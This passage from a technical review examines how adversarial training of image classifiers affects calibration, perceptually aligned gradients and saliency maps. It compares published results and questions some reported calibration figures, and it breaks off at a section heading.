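Lower confidence in errors can go together with worse calibration. If e is the error rate, o the overconfidence and u the underconfidence, then

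average confidence − accuracy = o·e − u·(1 − e)

and the ECE is at least as large as this difference, ignoring its sign. Here is an invented example:

| | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | Average confidence | Minimum ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95% | 80% | 98% | 97.1% | 0.02 |
| Robust network | 85% | 50% | 75% | 71.3% | 0.14 |

The robust network assigns far lower confidence to its mistakes, but it also assigns too little confidence to its correct answers, which are much more common. Grabinski and colleagues similarly write that robust models are consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

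For someone who wants to reject unreliable predictions, what matters is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Grabinski and colleagues give these values for two CIFAR-10 architectures:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square attack |
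|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under PGD attack, the ordinary networks were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and adversarial training reversed this. On clean images, the robust networks' confidence distinguished errors from correct predictions slightly less well, although the two groups performed about equally when averaged over all the CIFAR-10 models. On ImageNet, where there were only five robust networks, the ordinary network distinguished its errors best on clean images, and the robust ones did so best under attack.

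On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks were usually better at separating errors from correct predictions, but they were worse at it for fog, brightness, contrast and saturation. In Kireev and colleagues' ℓ2 series, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

Architecture may also affect these results. An adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with a different method of shrinking its feature maps reached an AUC of 0.89 on clean images, almost the same as the ordinary network. But its training recipe also differed from that of the robust network in the table, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

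### The reported calibration error on CIFAR-10

Grabinski and colleagues also report the average ECE of each group:

| Images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Square attack | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The very large apparent improvement on clean CIFAR-10 images depends on a figure of 0.67, which can't be the usual ECE of a confident and accurate network. In any bin where a network is overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the bin's error rate, because confidence can't exceed one. Overconfidence across all bins can therefore contribute no more to the ECE than the network's overall error rate. The ordinary networks in this comparison averaged about 92% accuracy, so overconfidence could contribute at most about 0.08.

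For a network with 92% accuracy and an ECE of 0.67, underconfidence could account for the rest only if average confidence were around 25%. However, Grabinski and colleagues describe the ordinary networks as highly confident in all their predictions.

Their definition of ECE suggests another possibility, because it includes an adjustable exponent p:

ECEₚ = ( average of |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|ᵖ )^(1/p)

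The usual ECE has p = 1. Larger exponents give more weight to the worst gaps, and at p = ∞ only the worst gap counts, even if it involves very few predictions. The paper and its appendix don't specify the exponent. With p = 2, an overconfident group with an 8% error rate could have an average score of at most √0.08, or about 0.28, so a score of 0.67 would require an exponent above 6.

Even a large exponent doesn't explain the results under attack. The ordinary networks' accuracy is 0% under AutoAttack and presumably close to that under PGD. When nearly every prediction is wrong, the gap in each bin is roughly the confidence in that bin, so a highly confident network's worst gap should be close to 1. The reported score is 0.68, almost the same as on clean images. Either the calculation measures something else or it contains a mistake. The figures of 0.67 and 0.19 are therefore poor evidence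 about how much adversarial training changes ECE.

If the robust networks' score of 0.19 is a standard ECE, at least some of them must be underconfident, as in the invented example. Their average clean accuracy was about 87%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.13.

On CIFAR-100, the two groups have nearly identical calibration scores on clean images, and the robust networks score slightly worse under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues caution that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as it is for the ordinary networks under PGD.

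The pairs also differ in more than adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues trained all the ordinary CIFAR networks with one recipe and no extra images, while the robust networks came from dozens of projects, some of which used large amounts of extra data. In one pair, a robust WideResNet-70-16 had 92.2% clean accuracy and its ordinary counterpart had 87.9%, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary recipe also used a weight decay of 0.01, twenty times the value that Kireev and colleagues used for all their networks. Guo and colleagues found that weight decay affects calibration, so this difference alone could bias the comparison.

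Extra training data could affect calibration a great deal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger relative of ImageNet, had calibration errors a little over half as large as those of models with similar architectures trained only on ImageNet. The result held for both convolutional networks and transformers. The comparison involved no adversarial training.

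### A dose series on corrupted images

Kireev and colleagues' dose series avoids these problems because its networks share an architecture, training data and weight decay. They measured ECE on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, with the usual 15 bins. ECE fell from 16.6% to 10.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which gave the highest accuracy in the series.

They then applied temperature scaling, to see whether adversarial training had merely lowered overall confidence. For each network, they searched a grid of temperatures for the one with the lowest ECE on the clean test images, and applied it unchanged to the corrupted ones:

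| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10-C | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 10.5% | 5.8% |

Most of the improvement remains after temperature scaling, so a change in overall confidence explains little of it. The gap between ordinary and ℓ∞ training shrinks from 5.8 to 4.6 points, and the ℓ2 gap from 6.1 to 5.5. The scaled scores may be a little optimistic for all three networks, because the corrupted images are altered copies of the test images used to set the temperature.

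Higher accuracy explains more of it. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on corrupted images, and an overconfident network that makes fewer mistakes has less room for calibration error. Dividing ECE by the error rate gives a rough check. The other methods in this table are data augmentations and the perceptual variant of adversarial training:

| Training | Error rate, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | ECE divided by error rate | ECE, ImageNet-100-C |
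|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4% | 16.6% | 0.65 | 10.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 17.3% | 10.8% | 0.62 | 12.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 16.6% | 10.5% | 0.63 | 9.4% |
| Perceptual adversarial | 15.9% | 9.9% | 0.62 | 9.1% |
| DeepAugment | 14.7% | 8.7% | 0.59 | not reported |
| AugMix | 13.4% | 6.9% | 0.51 | 7.5% |
| AugMix and perceptual | 11.5% | 4.5% | 0.39 | 4.7% |

Adversarial training alone hardly changes the ratio, so calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images improves about as much as expected from the higher accuracy on them. When the models are temperature-scaled, adversarial training lowers the ratio somewhat more, from 0.44 with ordinary training to 0.39 with ℓ∞ training and 0.35 with ℓ2 training, so higher accuracy may not fully explain the better calibration.

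The ImageNet-100 results fit this account. Adversarial training barely changed accuracy on corrupted images. ℓ2 and perceptual training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) slightly, but ℓ∞ training raised it from 10.0% to 12.4%. AugMix improved accuracy and calibration on both datasets, and adding perceptual adversarial training to it reduced ECE further on each.

On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that ECE tended to keep falling as the ℓ∞ budget rose, both with and without temperature scaling. Accuracy can't explain this at larger budgets, because the network trained at 8/255 was better calibrated than the ordinary network but slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The researchers point out that this trend is to be expected, since a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, its confidence and accuracy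 are both 10%. A falling ECE at high budgets may therefore reflect predictions that are becoming less informative.

### Conflicting results on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training improved calibration in one set of models and worsened it in another. As part of a comparison of 326 published ImageNet models, they tried to reproduce the earlier finding of an improvement, using three architectures that Grabinski and colleagues had used: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2. Average ECE was 0.272 for the ordinary networks and 0.088 for the robust ones, which appeared to confirm the finding. They then compared a more varied set of 11 pairs, including transformers and the newer convolutional family ConvNeXt, and the average calibration score worsened from 0.0056 to 0.0068. They attribute the disagreement to the narrow choice of models in the earlier work.

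The second result is weak evidence of harm. Its p-value was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference this large would not be very unusual if adversarial training had no effect. The 11 pairs are also not independent, because two of the nine ordinary networks appear twice and six of the pairs are ConvNeXt models.

The two results use different scales as well. The figures of 0.0056 and 0.0068 are geometric means of ECE and a second measure, the adaptive calibration error (ACE). ACE works as follows:

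1. For each class, take the probability that the model gives that class on every image.
2. Sort these probabilities into 15 adaptive ranges that follow where the predictions actually fall.
3. In each range, compare the average probability with how often the class is correct.
4. Average the gaps over all ranges and all 1,000 classes.

Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so most gaps are tiny and so is their average. If ECE is 0.05 and ACE is 0.0005, the combined score is √(0.05 × 0.0005) = 0.005. If a model's ECE doubles and its ACE halves, the combined score stays the same.

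The scores for individual models don't support the explanation that the choice of architectures reversed the result:

| Architecture | Combined score, ordinary | Combined score, robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 0.0034 | 0.0072 |
| Average of all 11 pairs | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The first two architectures were in the pool that appeared to show an improvement, but here their robust versions score worse. The averages imply that the mean score of the other eight pairs worsened from about 0.0067 to 0.0077, a smaller proportional change than in any of the three pairs listed.

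The ordinary networks' average ECE of 0.272 needs the most explanation. The three architectures have accuracies of 70%, 76% and 78% in the full list of models, which gives an average error rate of 25%. The average ECE is higher than that, so overconfidence alone can't account for it. Hesse and colleagues also report, for a different comparison, an average ECE of only 0.040 across five ordinary ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. If those two networks had the same scores in both comparisons, WideResNet-50-2 would need an ECE above 0.6 to bring the average of the three up to 0.272.

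The most likely explanation is that the comparisons used different sets of released weights and some of the ordinary networks behind the 0.272 figure were heavily underconfident. Compared with a baseline of 0.040, the robust networks' ECE of 0.088 would be worse, which agrees with the combined scores for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2.

Different training recipes can produce calibration differences of this size without any adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues compared five ResNet architectures under standard training and two modern recipes that combine stronger data augmentation, other loss functions and longer training. Average ECE was 0.040 with standard training, 0.085 with the 600-epoch recipe and 0.103 with the 300-epoch recipe. Adversarial training could therefore appear to improve or worsen calibration, depending on which non-adversarial recipe it is compared with.

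The ranking of training recipes can also depend on the metric. The 300-epoch recipe had a worse average ECE than the 600-epoch recipe, but a better combined score for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Both rankings are valid because ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class, while ACE also includes the probabilities of all the other classes.

These results suggest that, as in logistic regression, the direction of the effect depends on whether the ordinary network is overconfident or underconfident. Testing this would require training both networks in each pair with the same recipe and reporting average confidence minus accuracy as well as ECE. None of these studies reports both measures for matched networks on clean images.

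### Easily attacked inputs and illusory robustness

Calibration can also be compared across inputs within one network. According to Grabinski and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2021) attacked the inputs of ordinary networks and found that predictions on easily attacked inputs were badly calibrated. Qin and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models were better calibrated.

The finding about inputs gives some reason to expect a connection. A small change can reverse the network's prediction on an easily attacked input, but its confidence may not reflect this. If adversarial training moved the decision boundary away from such inputs, predictions on them might become more reliable. They might not, though, because a third factor could make an input both easy to attack and badly calibrated. For instance, an image that resembles few of the training examples might also lie near a boundary,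 and moving the boundary wouldn't make the image resemble more of them.

Miscalibration can also make a model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes models whose distorted confidence interferes with an attack without making them any harder to fool. Suppose, for example, that a two-class model gives the correct class a raw score 10 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient of the loss is small but usable. Multiplying both scores by 20 increases the lead to 200 and reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

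Like temperature scaling, multiplying the scores leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so every adversarial example that worked before still works, but the attack can no longer find it. An attacker who knows this can divide the scores by 20 before computing the gradient, which would return measured robust accuracy to its true value.

This matters for matched pairs because a training method that changes confidence could seem to change robustness, or the reverse. AutoAttack offers some protection. One of its PGD variants, as Hesse and colleagues describe it, uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, which stay the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. AutoAttack also includes the Square attack, which doesn't need gradients. Grabinski and colleagues counted a model as robust only if it had considerable accuracy under AutoAttack, so extreme confidence probably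 doesn't explain their models' robustness. Their robust models were also less confident than the ordinary ones, whereas false robustness of this kind requires extremely high confidence.

### Training for calibration and robustness together

Some methods make calibration part of the training objective. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Grabinski and colleagues mention among related work, trains a model to assign 100% probability to the correct class on clean images and equal probability to every class on attacked images (10% each on CIFAR-10). A user can then reject low-confidence predictions, many of which should come from attacked images.

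Standard adversarial training instead aims to make the network classify the attacked image correctly. Robust accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. It counts a wrong prediction on an attacked image as a failure even if the network's confidence is only 10% and the user would reject the prediction. A fairer comparison would also count how many clean images the user has to reject to catch a given share of the attacks.

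Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) propose a more recent method, evidential adversarial training, which still aims to classify attacked images correctly but changes how the network represents uncertainty. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. These parameters act like amounts of evidence for each class, so a 50% probability of "cat" can come from strong evidence for two classes or from little evidence for any. One part of the loss rewards accuracy and reliable uncertainty on clean images, and another trains the network to produce the same evidence for an attacked image as for the clean one. Sournac and colleagues report a better trade-off between robustness and uncertainty than earlier adversarial training methods.

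## Perceptually aligned gradients and which way the cause runs

The input gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise to people, while those of robust classifiers show the outlines and features of objects. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients. Adversarial training produces them, but so does at least one other way of making a classifier robust. Training a network directly for aligned gradients also makes it more robust. Robustness and aligned gradients probably both arise when a network stops responding to changes that make an image less realistic.

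### The original observation

Tsipras and colleagues compared matched ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They plotted the gradient of the loss for each test image, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients had no visible pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to people.

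Tsipras and colleagues then let PGD change each image by much more than the training budget. The result looked like a noisy version of the original when the network was ordinary, but often looked like an image of another class when the network was robust. Blending these images from the robust network with the originals gave plausible images in between. They judged all of this by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

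Their explanation resembles the hypothesis Salman and colleagues cite for transfer: robust networks ignore the changes people ignore, so any change that still affects the prediction has to be visible. This explains why the change must be large, but not why it should look like a dog instead of some other large pattern.

### Turning a gradient into an image

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate images from scratch. Their classifier was a ResNet-50 that they had trained adversarially on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. To make an image of a given class, they did the following:

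1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of the class, at a quarter of full resolution. This captures the typical colours and how pixels vary together.
2. Draw a random sample and enlarge it. The result is a blurry patch of colour.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the desired class with respect to every pixel.
4. Take a step of size 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
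5. If the image is now more than 40 from the starting point in ℓ2 distance, pull it back to 40.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 60 steps.

An ℓ2 distance of 40 typically means changing each pixel value by about 10% of its full range, compared with less than 1% for the training budget. The gradients therefore remain useful at distances far larger than those used in training.

The images are recognizable, but two standard measures of their quality give conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when images are varied and another classifier labels them confidently. It was 259 for these images, 233 for those from BigGAN (a leading image generator at the time) and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are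 in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the Inception Score probably overstates their quality.

The same procedure can fill in missing parts of a photograph or turn a sketch into a realistic picture. Santurkar and colleagues also cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues (2019) that changing a single activation in a robust network's second-to-last layer has a consistent visible effect, such as adding stripes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to steer diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The robust classifier led to better images than an ordinary one given the same random seed and class label.

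### Robustness without adversarial training

A matched pair can't separate robustness from the other effects of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, therefore made a classifier robust in another way, called randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier averages the outputs of a base network f over many noisy copies of the image:

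f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise), with normal noise of standard deviation σ

The classifier's prediction is provably constant within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. The base network in the main experiments was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added random noise, without adversarial attacks.

Kaur and colleagues then used gradient steps to raise a photograph's score for a target class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. With the same ℓ2 limit of 40, an ordinary network produced grainy versions of the original photograph, while the smoothed and adversarially trained networks both produced features of the target class. A larger σ makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. It also tended to produce one coherent object, while a small σ scattered parts of the object across the image. Some images still had the wrong overall structure, such as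 a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for aligned gradients. The evidence is again visual, and averaging may explain part of the effect, since averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input is known to make saliency maps look cleaner. This doesn't make the result spurious, because the averaged gradient is the true gradient of the smoothed classifier.

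### How much robustness is needed

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ∞ budgets. They report aligned gradients at all of them, including the smallest. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
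|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Aggarwal and colleagues describe the small-budget networks as not very robust, which is true at 8/255. But under an attack four times its training budget, the 1/255 network still classified a third of the images correctly, while the ordinary network got almost none right. The experiment shows that a little robustness is enough for aligned gradients and that networks can have them without losing clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that aligned gradients can occur without robustness.

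They also measured how well each network's heat maps locate birds in photographs, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. An ordinary ResNet-50 located 60.4% of the birds. Adversarial training raised this to 77.9% at a budget of 0.5, but only to 69.9% at a budget of 2. Classification accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.7% at a budget of 0.5 and to 70.0% at a budget of 2. Among the adversarially trained networks, the one with the smallest budget was best at both tasks. *MAGIC* (2022) takes advantage of this by using one "quasi-robust" classifier, trained at a small budget, for both accurate classification and image synthesis.

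### Training for aligned gradients directly

If aligned gradients were only a by-product of robustness, producing them in some other way should not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unaltered images with an extra term in the loss:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))]

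Here fₜ is the raw score of class t, g(x, t) is a target direction that should make the image look more like class t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The term is zero when every gradient points in its target direction. It ignores the gradients' length, unlike the older technique of penalizing large gradients.

Nobody knows the right directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the current image to a representative of class t: an arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the most similar image in a sample from the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which estimates the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. Subtracting the direction for images in general from the direction for images of class t gives an estimate of what makes an image look like t in particular.

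They then ran AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients toward one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients toward class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradients toward nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
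| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All four methods made the network far more robust, but each lowered clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. Under an ℓ2 attack of 1.0, the diffusion method reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the ℓ2 adversarially trained network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 66.0% under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training, and had much higher clean accuracy. Its advantage may come partly from the diffusion model, a second trained network that ordinary adversarial training doesn't use. But gradients toward the class average, which need no second network, also beat adversarial training on STL, with 58.9%.

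Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the new term to TRADES raised a wider network's ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% and its clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

These results show that the extra term causes robustness, but perceptual alignment might not be the reason. The crudest target gradient always points toward one fixed image. A score whose gradient points that way everywhere depends only on the distance to that image. Such a score is very smooth, and smoothness could weaken small attacks whatever the image looked like. A useful control would replace the image with a random pattern for each class. If the network became just as robust, its gradients' resemblance to real objects would not explain the robustness. None of the four sources of target gradients provides this control.

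### Why the two properties go together

In a linear classifier, robustness and alignment are nearly the same quantity. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x. Its input gradient is w, and the ℓ2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(angle between w and x)|

The image x = (3, 4) has length 5. If w = (3, 4), the gradient points exactly along the image and the boundary is 5 away. If w = (4, −2), the boundary is about 0.9 away. Doubling w changes neither distance, which may be why a penalty on direction alone can produce robustness. For this classifier, the direction of w determines both alignment and robustness, so it makes little sense to ask which causes the other.

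Deep networks are more complicated, and alignment with the image is only a rough measure of what people find meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation, which starts from the idea that realistic images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Turning a dog's head moves the image along this surface, while adding speckle moves it off. Training images all lie on the surface, so they don't determine how the network responds to changes that lead away from it.

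Ganz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset whose points all lie on one line in a plane, with the two classes alternating along it. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran so close to the line that a simple attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A network trained so that its gradients pointed toward the nearest neighbour also classified every clean test point correctly, and it kept 75.5% accuracy under the attack.

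Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if it responds less to changes that lead off the surface than to changes along it. They add random noise u to an image, take the part u_off that points off the surface, and compute

average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

They prove that, for very small normally distributed noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the surface. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the ratio is 16/25, or 64%. A low ratio therefore means the gradient mostly describes realistic changes. The proof is short because, to first order, the noise changes the output only through the gradient. The theorem is therefore close to restating one property in terms of the other.

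The more substantial claim is that robust training mainly reduces off-surface sensitivity, even though it penalizes sensitivity in every direction. The argument is that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, so removing it raises the ordinary loss. Off-surface sensitivity doesn't improve accuracy on realistic images, so training can remove it without raising that loss. *MAGIC* mentions an earlier conjecture by Kim and colleagues that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold.

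### Three regimes of robustness

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong ℓ2 adversarial training, randomized smoothing or a penalty on gradient length. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and measured how much each classifier's output changed when they added noise along the surface or off it. To measure alignment, they compared each input gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. They used LPIPS for this comparison, which measures visual similarity using another network's activations.

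All three methods went through the same stages as their strength increased:

| Regime | Response to off-surface changes | Response to changes along the surface | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Stronger than to changes along the surface | Strong | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned | Weaker than to changes along the surface | Still strong | High | Most aligned |
| Excessive | Weak | Weakening | Falls steeply | Less aligned |

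The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible with full knowledge of the data. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network shouldn't be more robust than this classifier, because it would then ignore real differences between the classes. Alignment also rose with robustness on ImageNet, and on a version with 64-pixel images it fell again when the networks became excessively robust. The bird-location results of Aggarwal and colleagues fit this pattern, since the benefit also shrank at larger budgets.

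Reports differ on whether a gradient penalty produces aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues write that earlier methods using such a penalty made networks robust without aligning their gradients. Srinivas and colleagues did find alignment, and Tsipras and colleagues cite a study by Ross and Doshi-Velez that found it for digits and letters. These two findings suggest that alignment doesn't depend on adversarial training, but they are weaker evidence for this than the results for randomized smoothing, because adversarial training with a small budget also acts approximately as a penalty on gradient length.

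Srinivas and colleagues measure alignment indirectly. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of ordinary images, but they use it to compare pictures of gradients. They also use a diffusion model as a substitute for the unknown optimal classifier. They acknowledge this second limitation, and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

### When a gradient looks right for the wrong reason

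A gradient can look like an object without showing what the network uses to classify it. Adding the same function h(x) to the raw score of every class doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, but it adds the gradient of h to the gradient of every score. If that gradient is large enough and looks like a dog, all the score gradients will look like a dog too. This doesn't affect the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. It can affect the gradients used by Kaur and colleagues and by Ganz and colleagues, which were of raw scores. However, a shared function can't satisfy Ganz and colleagues' extra loss term by itself, because the target directions differ between classes.

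Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found, according to Srinivas and colleagues, that the input gradients of robust models highlight the parts of an image that determine its label. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by dividing an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the optimal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor, and propose that a gradient is perceptually aligned exactly when it highlights only the signal.

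They tested this on handwritten digits with a letter "A" added to each image as a distractor. They added noise to either the digit or the letter to measure how much each affects the output, without relying on how the gradient looks. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to the letter relative to the digit. This is good evidence that the robust network ignored the letter, but the dataset is simple and its distractor is unrelated to the label.

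In real photographs, backgrounds often predict the label and are therefore part of the signal, so highlighting them is correct even if people would consider it a mistake. For example, Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras into horses. The results were implausible because the classifier had apparently associated horses with blue sky. The gradient looked wrong because it showed what the network had learned. Whether robust saliency maps are stable, faithful and useful to people has to be tested separately.

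### Recent comparisons across models

If gradient alignment and robustness are correlated strongly enough, we should be able to rank models by robustness without attacking them. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. They converted each image and its loss gradient into edge maps, measured how well the two matched, and averaged the result over ten images. They then ranked the models within four groups and compared each ranking with one based on PGD.

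On average, the two methods put 83.7% of model pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was about 96% among 13 classifiers tested against ℓ2 attacks, but only about 73% among five large vision-language models. Shuffling the gradient's pixels lowered average agreement to 62.1%, so agreement depends on where the gradient is strong as well as on its overall statistics. The method ranked vision transformers less reliably than most other architectures because their gradients tend to break up into patches. One vision-language model that came first in its group under PGD usually came fifth of seven by alignment, so a comparatively robust model can have rather poorly aligned gradients by this measure. The models differ in much more than robustness, and the correlation does not show which property causes the other.

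Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that most robust networks are still very far from human perception. They studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks by starting from pure pixel noise and following the gradient until the network was 90% confident in a chosen class. Repeating this many times gives a sample of all the inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. To estimate how many dimensions these inputs fill, they used the participation ratio:

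(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the sample along its j-th main direction. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. Natural images of one class had a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network the ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks it was still about 250.

Most of the sampled images looked like noise, even for a network with 43% robust accuracy. Only the most robust networks produced recognizable animals, and only for the few classes with the lowest ratios. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, these were horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140. Aggarwal and colleagues saw aligned gradients in much less robust networks, but they started from real photographs, and Santurkar and colleagues started from blurred colours typical of the class. Starting from noise is a much harder test.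 Sampling also stopped at 90% confidence, so if a small change was enough to make the network confident, the image still looked like noise.

The fixed threshold of 90% may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks' confidence on correctly classified images is typically only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A confidence of 90% is therefore unusually high for a robust network but fairly average for an ordinary one. A threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would be fairer.

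## Whether saliency maps become more useful to people

People rate saliency maps from adversarially trained networks higher than maps from ordinary ones, and the maps are usually sparser and steadier. Evidence is mixed on whether they describe the network's behaviour more accurately. Researchers have not yet shown in a matched pair of networks that such maps help people predict what a network will do or correct its mistakes.

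### Four qualities of a map

A saliency map can be sparse, stable, faithful to what the network uses, or useful to a person, and one quality doesn't guarantee another. For example, a map that always highlighted the same single pixel would be perfectly sparse and stable but uninformative.

The usual measure of sparsity is the Gini index:

G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (φ₍ₖ₎ / S) · (d − k + 0.5) / d

Here φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute importance in the map, S is the sum of the absolute importances and d is their number. If four pixels are equally important, the index is 0. If only one of the four has any importance, the index is 0.75, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

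Stability has an input side and an output side. For the input side, researchers add noise too weak to change the prediction and measure the structural similarity of the maps before and after. For the output side, they use relative output stability (ROS), which despite its name is higher for less stable maps:

ROS = largest value, over nearby images x′ with the same prediction, of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

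where φ is the map and z the network's raw scores. It compares the relative change in the map with the change in the scores.

A common test of faithfulness, called ROAD, removes the pixels that the map ranks highest:

1. Replace the most important pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on the altered images.
3. Repeat with more pixels, and average the drop over all the steps.

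A large drop suggests that the network was using those pixels. Measuring a map's usefulness requires human participants, and researchers can ask them what they think of the map or test what they can do with it.

### One network, three kinds of training

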